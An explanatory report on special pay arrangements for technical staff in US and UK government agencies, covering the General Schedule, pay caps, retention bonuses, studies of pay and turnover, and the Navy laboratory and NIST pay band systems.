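# Special pay for technical staff in government agencies, and whether it lasts

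## How government pay is set, and what a special pay regime changes

A special pay regime is a lawful arrangement under which a government pays a defined group of its staff more than its normal scale, or on a different basis. Governments usually turn to one when they need people whom private employers also want, such as engineers, bank examiners, security specialists and, more recently, researchers who can test advanced AI models. The premium is what such a person gets above what the normal scale would pay for the same job, and it can be a higher salary, an allowance or a bonus. US agencies have tried many versions since a Navy experiment in 1980, and the UK government runs a newer one at its AI Security Institute. The ordinary pay system they depart from explains most of their odd features.

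### The General Schedule and its ceiling

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central human resources agency, administers the normal federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS). According to OPM's *Fact Sheets*, this one scale covers more than 1.5 million employees in over 400 occupations. That is about 60 percent of civilian federal employees, according to Go Government, a site for federal job seekers.

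Grade, step and place of work determine a GS salary. Agencies assign each job to one of 15 grades by its difficulty, its responsibility and the qualifications it needs. OPM's *General Schedule* says that a bachelor's degree typically qualifies someone for GS-5 and a master's degree for GS-9. Each grade has ten steps, and each step raises pay by about 3 percent. A new hire normally starts at step 1, although an agency may offer a higher step to someone with superior qualifications. An employee whose work is acceptable waits one year for each of steps 2 to 4, two years for each of steps 5 to 7, and three years for each of steps 8 to 10, so moving from step 1 to step 10 takes 18 years.

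Locality pay then adds a percentage that depends on where the employee works. In 2026 it ranges from 17.06 to 46.34 percent across 58 areas, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026). An engineer at GS-13, step 1, in Washington has a base rate of $90,925, and the local 33.94 percent adds $30,860, for a salary of $121,785. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* lists $158,322 for the same job at step 10.

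Congress intended locality pay to narrow the pay gap with outside employers. The U.S. Code sets a nine-year schedule for reducing the gap in each area to 5 percent. But a single percentage applies to every GS job in an area, so a software engineer and a budget analyst at the same grade and step earn the same, regardless of what private firms would offer them. The president can also replace the scheduled raises with an alternative plan. The plan for January 2026 raised pay by 1 percent and left locality percentages unchanged. For 2027, the White House intends to freeze civilian pay, with exceptions for law enforcement, according to Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026). By late November, dozens of unions were asking Congress for a raise of at least 3.8 percent, the same outlet reported in *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump’s federal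 pay freeze* (2026).

The pay cap limits every GS salary, including locality pay, to the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate five-level scale for senior political office-holders. In 2026 that rate is $197,200. Level IV is largely the rank of assistant secretaries, the appointees who run parts of a department; the U.S. Code's *Positions at level IV* includes 11 of them at Commerce and 19 at Defense. The maximum salary for a GS engineer therefore depends on the official salary of a political appointee, not on the market for engineers. Congress has for some time frozen the pay that certain appointees actually receive, but *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, by OPM's director (Kupor, 2025), confirms that the official, unfrozen rates still set the limits for everyone else.

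A cap causes pay compression when it pushes senior and junior staff onto nearly the same salary. This is clearest in the top two grades. The figures below come from OPM's Washington and San Francisco tables, and the last row extends the ordinary step size past the cap.

| Grade and step, 2026 | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| GS-14, step 1 | $143,913 | $157,236 |
| GS-14, step 10 | $187,093 | $197,200 |
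| GS-15, step 1 | $169,279 | $184,950 |
| GS-15, step 10 | $197,200 | $197,200 |
| GS-15, step 10, if there were no cap | about $220,000 | about $240,000 |

In San Francisco, ten of the twenty steps in grades GS-14 and GS-15 pay the capped rate of $197,200. A GS-15 manager at step 10 earns no more than a GS-14 subordinate at step 9. An employee there who reaches GS-15, step 3, has 16 years of step increases left, but none of them will raise their pay unless the cap goes up. Senior-level and scientific posts outside the GS pay up to $228,000 at agencies whose appraisal system OPM has certified, but they don't come with locality pay.

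Both compression and special pay can damage internal equity, which means that people doing comparable work in the same organization get comparable pay and believe they do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, sets its own salary ranges. For one pay band in Washington, GAO's *2026 Pay Tables* (2026) list a range of $127,582 to $197,200 for IT staff and $117,929 to $187,680 for everyone else in the band. The IT minimum is about 8 percent higher.

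### Delegated pay in the United Kingdom

British departments have no common pay scale below the Senior Civil Service. Each sets pay for its own staff, within limits published every year by the Cabinet Office, the ministry responsible for managing the civil service. The *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) limits the increase in a department's pay costs to 3.5 percent. The department can divide the increase unevenly among staff, and new allowances normally count toward the limit. The department's own minister approves the award. To exceed the limit, a department must make a business case showing that pay, rather than some other feature of the workplace, causes its staffing problems, and that savings will cover the cost in the medium term. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury decides, or officials do if the case covers fewer than 500 staff and exceeds the limit by less than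 1 percent. For digital, data and cyber staff, a department can adopt a shared framework of allowances based on capability, with approval from the Government Chief People Officer or an equivalent. These allowances don't count toward the 3.5 percent, and the department usually pays for them by cutting its use of contractors. The Cabinet Office will not approve new arrangements in which pay rises automatically with time served, so departments cannot introduce anything like the GS step. The government sets senior civil servants' pay centrally, with advice from an independent review body (*Guidance on the Senior Civil Service Pay Award 2025/26*).

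### Five ways around the scale

Special salary rates stay closest to the GS. They are higher pay tables for a named occupation, a place, or both. Under the U.S. Code's *Special pay authority*, OPM can create one if it finds that hiring or keeping staff is "significantly handicapped", for instance because outside employers pay much more or because the post is remote. The lowest salary in the new table can be up to 30 percent above the grade's ordinary maximum, before locality pay. Special rates cannot exceed level IV, so they don't help anyone already at that cap. OPM can revise a table, and an agency head can remove a category of staff from it by written notice, effective the next pay period. OPM can also act at the president's direction, as it did in January 2026, when it used special rates to give certain law enforcement staff a 3.8 percent raise while other employees got 1 percent.

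An employee gets the special rate or the locality rate, whichever is higher. If OPM sets a special rate table 40 percent above base pay, the premium over the locality rate in Washington, where locality pay is 33.94 percent, is only about 6 percent of base pay. Each later rise in the locality percentage reduces that premium unless OPM also raises the table.

A retention incentive is a payment on top of salary for an employee who is likely to leave federal service. The regulation, in the copy that CustomsMobile hosts, gives an authorized agency official sole discretion over whether to pay it, subject to OPM's oversight, and requires that the employee's performance be at least "Fully Successful". OPM's *Retention Incentive Payment and Termination Calculations* limits the incentive to 25 percent of basic pay for an individual and 10 percent each for members of a group, and bars payment in advance.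 OPM can raise the limit to 50 percent, though for groups its *Retention Incentives (likely to leave the Federal service)* requires a critical agency need. The agency is also responsible for ending the payment. If the employee has signed an agreement to stay for a set period, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuation, reduction, and termination of retention incentives* (2023) requires a written review at least once a year.

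A separate limit on total pay, $253,100 for most employees in 2026, applies to salary and incentive together. A 50 percent incentive for an engineer with a salary of $197,200 would be $98,600, but the engineer could receive only $55,900 of it that year under the limit.

A pay band combines several grades into one wide salary range. The Commerce Department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) group the 15 grades into five bands, and in Alaska the band that covers GS-13 and GS-14 runs from $120,348 to $196,146. A manager can start a strong recruit well above the bottom of the band, or raise a good performer's pay without waiting for a scheduled step increase or a vacancy at a higher grade. The top band still stops at $197,200, so banding in this system lets pay rise faster but doesn't raise the maximum. Congress can write bands into an agency's own law, and then only Congress can remove them. OPM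 can also approve bands as a demonstration project, which is a trial with a set end date that OPM or the agency can end early.

Some agencies take some of their staff out of the GS altogether, through a separate pay system in the excepted service, which consists of federal jobs that agencies fill outside the normal competitive hiring rules. Excepted status alone doesn't raise pay, and many excepted employees earn ordinary GS salaries. The different pay comes from a second power, which Congress grants by statute, for a department head to define a set of jobs and set their rates. Congress can repeal that power or attach a sunset, a date on which it ends unless renewed, and the department head can stop putting people into the system. Staff outside the GS also lose its automatic features. Locality pay, for example, reaches other pay systems only if their own law provides it or if the president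 or officials acting for him extend it, as they did again for several groups in December 2025.

Highly paid term appointments suit an agency that wants a few outstanding people for a few years. Congress typically authorizes a limited number of posts with a pay ceiling above the GS cap, and the agency head chooses who fills them. Each appointment ends on a fixed date unless the agency renews it, so nobody has to decide to stop paying. The authority to make these appointments ends when Congress repeals it or lets it expire.

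When a special pay regime ends, the government has to decide how to pay the people still on it. When a pay experiment at the FBI's New York office ended in 1993, Congress protected the total pay of agents and other staff who stayed in the covered jobs, but reduced their special payments by the amount of every later raise, whether from a promotion, a step or the annual adjustment. The premium disappeared over the following years. Similarly, under a general rule, employees paid above the top of their range get half the increase when that top rises.

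### Where the money comes from

An agency that is allowed to pay higher salaries still needs the money to do so. In US budgeting, an authorization lets an agency do something or caps what it may spend, and an appropriation provides the money. Separate committees of Congress usually write the two, often in different years. An agency can therefore have permanent authority to pay engineers $250,000 but lack the budget to hire any.

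Most agencies depend on yearly appropriations. A premium for specialists often has no separate budget line and comes out of the same account as other salaries, so in a tight year, paying it can mean cutting other jobs. Spending laws can also set pay rules. For example, the temporary funding law of November 12, 2025, extended the freeze on political appointees' pay only to January 30, 2026.

Some regulators instead collect fees from the companies they supervise and may spend the money without waiting for the annual appropriations bill. This protects salaries in a bad budget year, but only a body with an industry to charge can do this, and Congress can change the terms. A third group of offices sells services to other agencies and covers its payroll from the revenue. These offices do not have to seek their own appropriation, but they depend on their customers having the budget and continuing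 to buy.

### Four tests of lasting

There are four tests of whether a pay regime has lasted, and a regime can pass some while failing others: whether it is still in law, whether it is still funded, whether agencies still use it, and whether the premium has kept its value relative to prices and outside pay.

An invented example shows how a special pay power can remain in law after it stops raising anyone's pay. Congress gives a Harbor Safety Agency permanent power to pay 40 software engineers up to $180,000 each, when the GS cap is $150,000, and appropriates $1.2 million a year to cover the difference. In the third year, appropriators drop the $1.2 million but leave the authorizing law unchanged. The director keeps the existing engineers by leaving other posts vacant, but hires no more. In the sixth year, a new director, tired of complaints from staff on normal pay, lets the last special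 appointments expire. The law fixes the special limit at $180,000, while the GS cap rises by 2 percent a year and reaches about $182,800 after ten years. The special power is still in force at that point, but its limit is lower than the normal cap.

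## What studies of public pay show about quitting, recruiting and resentment

### The gap with private pay

Special pay makes sense only if outside employers pay more for the same people. Whether they pay more than the federal government depends heavily on education. The latest official comparison, the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), used a household survey covering 1,155 federal and 25,564 private employees. It adjusted for education, occupation, experience, location, employer size and demographic traits, so the private figures below describe people who resemble federal staff in those respects.

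| Highest qualification | Federal wage per hour | Private wage per hour | Federal wage relative to private | Same, including benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | $33.90 | $28.90 | +17% | +40% |
| Some college | $37.20 | $33.10 | +12% | +38% |
| Bachelor's degree | $45.40 | $50.60 | −10% | +5% |
| Master's degree | $51.40 | $61.80 | −17% | −4% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | $62.30 | $87.40 | −29% | −22% |

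Over a working year of 2,080 hours, the wage gap in the last row comes to about $52,000. Federal benefits more than make up the wage gap for people with a bachelor's degree, but do almost nothing to close it for people with doctorates, whose benefits cost about the same in both sectors. Even where benefits cost enough to close the gap, employees may value them at less than they cost. Much of the federal advantage in benefits is a pension, and CBO cites research in which workers would give up pay equal to only a small part of the cost of a better pension.

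Between 2011 and 2015, federal employees with a bachelor's degree earned 5 percent more than their private-sector counterparts, but by 2022 they earned 10 percent less. CBO attributes most of the change to annual GS raises that were smaller than private wage growth.

The pay gap is also mostly among the highest earners. The median federal employee with a bachelor's degree earned more than the median private one. The federal average was lower because the best-paid private employees earned much more than the best-paid federal ones. Among managers, the pay range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 44 percent narrower in government, which may reflect the pay caps. An across-the-board raise would therefore give a lot of money to people who would not earn more in the private sector.

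These figures probably understate the pay gap for AI and cyber specialists, because the last row averages physicians, lawyers and scientists of every kind, and CBO leaves out stock options, which technology firms often use to pay engineers. But part of the measured gap comes from comparing agencies with large firms, which pay better than small ones. Without that adjustment for employer size, the overall wage gap shrinks from 10 percent to 4 percent. The survey also can't measure talent or motivation, so the table doesn't show what a particular federal employee could earn elsewhere.

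### Whether bonuses keep people

The best evidence on retention payments comes from the US military, which promotes its senior ranks from within and constantly changes its reenlistment bonuses. Defense Department spending on these bonuses rose from $891 million in 2000 to $1.4 billion in 2008, and Congress asked what the money was achieving. In response, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, built statistical models of each service. Asch, Heaton and colleagues (2010), in *Do Bonuses Affect Enlistment and Reenlistment?*, estimated that without any bonuses in 2007, the share of Army soldiers who reenlisted after their first term would have fallen from 39 to 35 percent. Enns (1977), in an earlier RAND study, *Reenlistment Bonuses and First-Term Retention*, also found that bonuses raised first-term reenlistment in the early 1970s.

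The bonus had a real effect, and some of the alternative models gave a larger one. But by the main estimate, about 35 of every 39 soldiers who reenlisted would have done so without it.

*Bonuses, Buy-outs, and Worker Sorting in the Public Sector* (Patterson, Petkun and Skimmyhorn, 2025) examines which soldiers stay in the Army because of reenlistment bonuses. The Army sets bonus offers by rank, occupation, years of service and special skills, and everyone in a category gets the same offer, however good they are. Because the offers change often, the study could compare similar soldiers who were offered different bonuses because they had to decide at different times. It covers about 1.8 million enlistment terms that ended between 1997 and 2015. A $10,000 offer raised the probability of reenlistment by 2.1 percentage points on average.

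The effect was larger, at 2.8 points, for soldiers who scored ten points below average on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the military's test of cognitive ability. Soldiers in the top fifth barely responded. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured ability by how quickly a soldier made sergeant. They found suggestive evidence that more able soldiers differ from others in their taste for military service, their patience and their need for cash.

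An agency that offers all its engineers the same flat bonus might therefore keep average performers and still lose the best. The comparison with soldiers is limited because they are mostly young and a reenlistment bonus requires a commitment of several years, whereas a civilian engineer can usually resign at any time. The estimates are also averages across all Army occupations, not just technical ones, although the services do pay bonuses to cyber troops too.

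### What happens when pay falls

California's city managers are a closer match for senior specialists. They are appointed professionals who run a city's administration, are usually its best-paid employees, and can take their skills elsewhere. In July 2010, the Los Angeles Times revealed that Bell, a city of 35,000 people, was paying its manager close to $800,000 a year. The state then required all cities to post salaries online. *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas 2014) compared 172 cities that had never disclosed their manager's pay with 296 where it was already public.

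By 2012, managers' pay in the newly disclosing cities had fallen by about 7 percent relative to the others, and their quit rate had risen by about 75 percent. Managers quit in 25 percent of these cities in the three years before the mandate, and disclosure raised that share by roughly 18 percentage points over the next three. Replacing them also became harder, at least among the 77 cities where pay had been $200,000 or more. Vacancies lengthened from 100 to 153 days in the newly disclosing cities and shortened from 122 to 109 days in the rest. The share of new hires who had run a city or county before fell from 42 to 22 percent in the newly disclosing cities and declined slightly in the rest. Mas treats the hiring evidence as only suggestive.

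Cities cut pay most where the manager earned more than $200,000. Among cities above that level, 40 percent of those newly disclosing salaries had dropped below it by 2012, compared with 7 percent of the others. Pay at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the same cities' workforces did not fall. Cities cut pay as much for managers who earned less than population, household income and staff numbers would predict as for those who earned more, so councils were not correcting overpayment. Mas concludes that the public dislikes high salaries as such.

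A special pay regime creates a small number of salaries of this kind, and a council or minister can remove the premium under public pressure without changing the law. Taken at face value, the quit figure means that each 1 percent cut in pay raised quitting by about 11 percent, far more than earlier research had found. That estimate is uncertain because some managers may have left over the hostile publicity, and the press reports Mas used to identify quits may describe forced departures as voluntary. Still, this evidence hardly supports the claim that highly paid public managers have no other job options.

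### Recruiting

Higher pay might attract better applicants, or it might attract people who care more about money than about public service. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) tested this during a 2011 drive by Mexico's government to hire 350 community development agents for poor and violent regions. The program advertised a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41.

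All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering IQ, personality and attitudes to public service. J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, reports in its summary *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* that applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test. They had also earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on motivation for public service, so the higher pay did not deter people who wanted to serve the public.

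The researchers then assigned job offers at random among eligible applicants. At the lower wage, 42.9 percent accepted, and the higher wage raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points. The higher wage made the most difference for unattractive posts. Each extra ten kilometers from home cut acceptance by 2.7 points among people offered the lower wage and had virtually no effect among those offered the higher one. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that raising the wage by 1 percent increases the supply of recruits by about 2 percent.

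This is the strongest evidence on recruiting, because the salary each person saw was chosen at random. It doesn't show whether the better-qualified recruits did better work, since nobody measured their performance on the job. The applicants had been earning 4,276 pesos on average, so one advertised salary was a little below what they were used to and the other a little above. The Mexican results therefore can't show how many more AI researchers would accept a job if an agency raised its salary from one-third to one-half of a private offer. The finding on motivation is probably more applicable, and it doesn't support the worry that a higher salary will fill a testing laboratory with people who are only there for the money.

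### How colleagues react

A premium for some staff also changes how everyone else sees their own pay. In 2008, the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the salaries of California's state employees online, including University of California staff. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of employees at three of the university's campuses about the website. A few days later, they surveyed everyone about their pay, their job and whether they planned to look for a new one.

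The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19 percent to almost 50 percent. At the Los Angeles campus, 87 percent of the people who visited the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department. The main analysis covers 6,411 people whose answers the researchers could match to salary records, and splits them by whether they earned more or less than the median for their department and type of job.

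Among those below the median, satisfaction with pay and work fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who were "very likely" to look for a new job within a year rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about 20 percent. The share who were both dissatisfied and very likely to look rose by 5.2 points, or about 40 percent. People above the median became no happier. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department. These averages include employees who ignored the email, so the effect on the rest was probably larger.

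Only about one in five employees answered the survey, and those who had received the email were less likely to answer than those who hadn't. To check whether this distorted the results, the researchers sent some Los Angeles staff a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' salaries. This email reduced responses by about as much, which suggests that people were tired of emails rather than reacting to what they had learned. The study has only suggestive evidence on actual departures.

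Card and colleagues also found that a person's rank in the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap. If that holds for special pay, halving a specialist's premium may do little to reduce resentment if the specialist still earns more than everyone else on the team. Most employees compared themselves with others in their own department, so a separate unit with its own pay system might cause less trouble than three highly paid people in an existing team.

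How well this applies to AI and cyber staff depends on what their colleagues consider fair. The university employees saw salaries without any explanation for them. A policy analyst might accept that a machine learning engineer earns more, just as hospital administrators accept what surgeons earn. An engineer on normal pay who does the same work as a specially paid recruit has a much stronger complaint.

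### The cost of keeping one more person

A retention bonus goes to everyone in the scheme who stays, including people who never intended to leave. To find what it costs to keep one more person, divide the total payout by the number of people who stay because of it:

cost per extra person kept = bonus × stayers with the bonus ÷ (stayers with the bonus − stayers without it)

In a hypothetical office of 100 specialists, 85 would stay for another year without a bonus. The director promises $20,000 to everyone who stays, and 90 do. The office pays $1.8 million in bonuses, or $360,000 for each of the five extra people it keeps. The other 85 receive $1.7 million of the total, though they would have stayed anyway.

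Suppose the director instead offers the bonus only to 20 people who seem likely to leave. The bonus raises the number who stay from 10 to 14. The table compares the two schemes with a third, in which the director picks 20 people at random.

| Who gets the offer | Would stay anyway | Stay with the bonus | Total cost | Cost per extra person kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 staff | 85 | 90 | $1,800,000 | $360,000 |
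| 20 people likely to leave | 10 | 14 | $280,000 | $70,000 |
| 20 people chosen at random | 17 | 18 | $360,000 | $360,000 |

The targeted scheme keeps four people instead of five, for less than a sixth of the money. The random scheme costs at least as much per person kept as paying everybody, so the saving depends entirely on the director correctly predicting who is about to leave.

The formula can be applied to the Army results. The effect that Patterson and colleagues report implies that about 58 percent of soldiers would have reenlisted without the $10,000 offer and about 60 percent did with it. For every 100 soldiers, the Army would pay about $604,000 to keep 2.1 more. That is nearly $290,000 each, or about $72,000 per extra year of service over a four-year term. Asch and colleagues put the Army's cost much lower, at $24,900 per extra year in 2008 dollars, and the Air Force's at $70,200.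 The two Army estimates may differ partly because bonuses also persuade people to sign up for longer terms, which a simple headcount doesn't include.

Whether $360,000 is too much depends on what it costs to lose someone. An office that can hire and train a replacement for $100,000 should let people leave. But the same bonus may be worth paying if the person is one of a handful who can run a certain kind of test and the post would stay empty for months.

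Targeting is harder to defend to colleagues because it rewards people for being ready to leave. The most convincing evidence that someone might go is an outside job offer, so staff learn that they can get $20,000 by applying for other jobs. An equally good engineer who is happy in the office gets nothing. In the invented office, if four of the other 80 staff leave because they resent the scheme, the director has spent $280,000 and kept no more staff than without it. The California survey measured intentions more than departures, so it doesn't establish how likely such resignations are, but it shows that people who learn they are paid less than their colleagues start thinking about other jobs.

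Paying everyone in a job category avoids that argument but costs more. The US civilian cyber defense agency, CISA, did roughly this with its retention bonuses. The Army has taken a middle course by varying payments sharply by occupation. In 2008, its enlistment bonuses for fire support specialists were more than six times those for armament repairers, according to Asch and colleagues. Soldiers may dislike that difference, but it follows a published rule and doesn't depend on a commander's view of their loyalty.

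### What agencies know about their own staff

To work out the cost per person kept, an agency needs to know how many specialists it employs, how many leave, and how many would have left without the payment. The last number can only be estimated, and many US agencies have trouble with the first two.

OPM introduced an online dashboard of the federal cyber workforce in 2023. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) examined its use at six agencies, two picked at random from each of three groups with large, medium and small IT budgets. Five of the agencies did not use the dashboard, and neither did OPM. The sixth, the General Services Administration, used the public version to compare its staff with the government as a whole.

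The dashboard shows pay, length of service, retirements and departures, but it gives percentages instead of headcounts because OPM did not want to expose how many cyber staff each agency has. Agencies can ask OPM for their own numbers, but Justice Department officials said they had asked for access twice and heard nothing. In August 2025, the dashboard was still showing data from September 2024. After the launch, OPM had stopped tracking who used the dashboard, and it could not tell GAO what it had cost. OPM partially agreed with GAO's recommendation to gather this information and then either improve the dashboard or shut it down. It also pointed to a general workforce data site it had opened in January 2026.

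The five agencies that ignored the dashboard said they had better tools of their own, so its disuse doesn't prove that agencies are uninformed. It is more worrying that most civilian agencies lacked good data on the size and cost of their cyber workforce, a September 2025 finding that GAO repeats in the same report. GAO made four recommendations to the White House's cyber office, which had carried out none of them by March 2026.

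Agencies know even less about whether their remedies work. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) covers the five civilian departments with the most cyber employees. All five reported trouble with funding, recruitment and retention and had taken steps to deal with it, but none had checked whether those steps helped. The Commerce Department, which houses the US government's center for testing AI models, agreed that it should find out and told GAO it expected to finish by February 2030.

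## Pay bands at Navy laboratories and NIST, and the failed attempt to extend them

The Navy's experiment with pay bands is one of the few special pay systems that officials compared with similar workplaces from the start. It grew out of hiring problems at the Naval Weapons Center at China Lake, a laboratory in the California desert. In 1979 the center needed 85 new scientists and engineers but hired only 35, whose college grades averaged 2.7 out of 4. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 had just allowed OPM to waive parts of personnel law for demonstration projects, each limited to five years and 5,000 employees. China Lake and the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego started the first such project in July 1980.

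### Raises for performance instead of time served

The two laboratories sorted their staff into career paths, such as engineers and technicians, and merged the GS grades in each path into a few bands. According to the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *General Information and Reference Sources for Employees* (1996), a staff handbook from China Lake's successor organization, the third band for engineers ran from the bottom of GS-12 to the top of GS-13. It had 24 increments, each worth about 1.5 percent of the band's highest salary. Supervisors also took over deciding which level a job belonged to, by choosing phrases from a menu in less than 20 minutes instead of consulting a five-foot stack of standards.

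An annual performance rating, rather than length of service, determined how many pay increments an employee got. Supervisors assessed their staff, and a board of managers decided which of the best performers received a 1, the top rating, and which received a 2. Ordinary good performers received a 3. Staff rated 4 or 5 got no increments and also lost half or all of the annual raise that GS employees receive automatically.

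China Lake paid for the increments from a pool of 2.4 percent of payroll. That was roughly what it had spent during the 1970s on step increases and on promotions that the bands made unnecessary, such as those from GS-12 to GS-13. In fiscal year 1984 it added a second pool, of 0.8 percent, for one-time bonuses. Under a midpoint rule, an engineer who reached increment 13 needed a rating of 1 or 2 to go further, which kept ordinary performers from rising to the top of the band.

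A hypothetical engineer joins at the bottom of that band. At 2026 Washington rates, the band would run from about $102,400 to $158,300, and an increment would be worth about $2,330. The figures below exclude annual raises.

| Pay system and career | Salary after five years |
|---|---|
| GS, never promoted | $116,100 |
| GS, promoted to GS-13 after three years | $129,900 |
| Band, one increment a year | $114,100 |
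| Band, two increments a year | $125,700 |
| Band, three increments a year | $137,400 |

An excellent engineer in the band, who gets three increments a year, overtakes a promoted GS colleague in pay without changing jobs. An adequate engineer, who gets one increment a year, earns slightly less than on the GS at first, and their salary stops rising after 13 years, at about $132,700. A GS-12 who is never promoted reaches almost the same salary, but only after 18 years.

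Managers used the system mainly to separate good staff from very good staff. In 2002 they gave only six people at China Lake, or 0.2 percent, a rating of 4 or 5 on a scale where 1 is the best rating, according to GAO's *Human Capital* (2004). Among staff who got permanent raises, the average was 5.3 percent for a rating of 1, 3.4 percent for a 2 and 1.8 percent for a 3, on top of the annual raise.

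### What the evaluations found

OPM compared the two laboratories with two other Navy research centers that stayed on the GS. The demonstration laboratories were better at recruiting and keeping staff, particularly those with the highest ratings. China Lake's need for new scientists and engineers rose to between 125 and 175 a year, and it met that need except during hiring freezes. Its offers included higher starting salaries, and the recent graduates it hired had an average GPA of 3.3. Turnover among scientists and engineers fell from about 8 percent in 1980 to 4 percent in 1982 and 1983, then settled at about 6 percent until the Navy began shrinking its workforce in the 1990s.

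According to OPM's *Demonstration Projects and Alternative Personnel Systems*, the laboratories kept more of their high performers while more low performers left, but its summary gives no departure rates for either group. In a later project for Defense Department acquisition staff, managers compared each person's salary with their contribution. In 2002, 31.6 percent of those they considered overpaid left, against 10.2 percent of those they considered underpaid. Some of that difference may be due to retirement, since people with long careers tend to have high salaries.

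Staff support for the Navy project grew slowly, from 29 percent in 1979, the year before it began, to more than half in 1984 and 71 percent in 1998, according to OPM survey figures in Government Executive's *Coming Together* (2003). The rise may partly reflect changes in who answered the surveys, because the laboratories brought in new groups of staff over the years, and people who disliked the system could leave or never apply.

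The cost was modest. OPM found that over ten years, average salaries rose 2 to 3 percent more than at the comparison centers. GAO's *Federal Personnel* (1988) put the increase in salary costs at about 1 percent a year, which would add up to much more over a decade. The yearly figures GAO published in 2004 help explain the difference, since they show that the gap widened for three years and then stopped growing.

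GAO accepted that the system was workable and that employees were generally satisfied, but found too little data to support OPM's conclusion that the project had improved recruitment, retention and the laboratories' effectiveness. It recommended closer monitoring of future evaluations, and OPM agreed.

The evaluation has several weaknesses. Nobody assigned the laboratories to the two pay systems at random, and with only two under each, hiring by a local employer could have affected the results. The early fall in turnover coincided with a recession, when fewer people quit their jobs in general. The laboratories also changed hiring, job classification, appraisals and layoff rules at the same time as pay, and OPM acknowledges that it could not separate the effects of these changes. Its evidence on "high performers" relies on ratings by the managers who ran the system. The evaluation therefore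 supports the whole package better than it supports pay bands alone, and it provides little evidence on whether the laboratories did better research.

### From trial to permanent law

Without waiting for better evidence, Congress extended the project in 1984 and 1988 and removed its end date in 1994. It also lifted the limit of 5,000 employees in 1984. The 1994 law let other defense laboratories run their own versions. As of a 2019 Defense Department notice in the Federal Register, those versions still had to be "generally similar in nature" to China Lake's.

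By then the idea had long since spread to a civilian agency. In 1986 Congress ordered the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), to start a similar system by January 1988. A 1984 survey cited in The Scientist's *U.S. to Test New Pay Plan For Scientists* found that scientists and engineers starting in government earned about half as much as their private-sector peers. The bureau's main difficulty was hiring rather than keeping staff. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (1988) recorded that only 4.7 percent of its research staff had left in 1987.

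NIST created four career paths with five bands each. Supervisors score staff out of 100. Employees are grouped into pay pools that share a budget for raises, and each pool's managers decide how large a raise each score earns. People low in a band can get larger percentage raises than those near its top. Supervisors can earn up to 6 percent more than the band's normal maximum. NIST could also pay recruitment and retention bonuses, but used them sparingly.

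OPM reported that NIST kept more of its high performers than comparison sites did and that its staff became less likely to leave over pay. OPM also found that NIST salaries were about 10 percent above comparable GS salaries after eight years. NIST's managers had chosen to spend more to compete with private employers. The table, based on GAO's 2004 figures, shows how far average salaries in four laboratory projects had grown ahead of or behind those of their GS comparison groups.

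| Gap in cumulative salary growth, in percentage points | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Lake and San Diego, from 1980 | +2.7 | +3.1 | +4.6 | +4.5 | +3.9 |
| NIST, from 1988 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +5.2 | +7.6 | +9.2 |
| Navy's Dahlgren division, from 1998 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −3.0 | −5.5 | n/a |
| Naval Research Laboratory, from 1999 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −3.2 | n/a | n/a |

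Pay bands can evidently cost more or less than the GS, depending on how much managers put into the pools. Average salaries also change when a laboratory hires many junior people or loses senior ones, and GAO warned that these figures could not show whether total salary costs were higher. The Navy laboratories and NIST had another reason to limit salaries. They earned part of their income by selling services, and could lose customers if higher salaries pushed up their prices.

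Congress made NIST's system permanent in 1996, and it still sets pay. NIST's current pay chart, *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), matches the bands to GS grades, adds the same locality pay, and stops at the GS cap, although NIST has a separate power to hire a few experts at much higher pay. The system has lasted in both law and use, but the premium for its most senior researchers shrinks as their pay approaches the cap.

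### The National Security Personnel System

The Defense Department used the laboratories as a model for a much larger pay system. In late 2003 Congress gave it the power to redesign pay for its civilian staff, and the department told GAO that it would build the best practices of the demonstration projects into a new National Security Personnel System (NSPS). The law also let the department limit collective bargaining, which unions challenged in court. Congress restored bargaining rights in 2008 but left the performance pay in place. By 2009 NSPS covered about 211,000 people, according to the Defense Business Board's *DSB Review of the National Security Personnel System 2009* (2009). Only 10,000 of them had been through three rounds of performance pay.

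Supervisors rated staff from 1 to 5, and higher ratings earned more "pay shares" in a local pool. The value of a share depended on how many shares the pool's managers awarded. Suppose two pools each have ten people on the same salary and $20,000 for raises, and that a rating of 3 earns two shares and a 4 earns four. If two people in the first pool get a 4 and the rest get a 3, there are 24 shares, and each person with a 3 receives $1,667. If five people in the second pool get a 4 and the rest get a 3, there are 30 shares, and each person with a 3 receives $1,333. At China Lake, by contrast, an employee could look up what an increment was worth.

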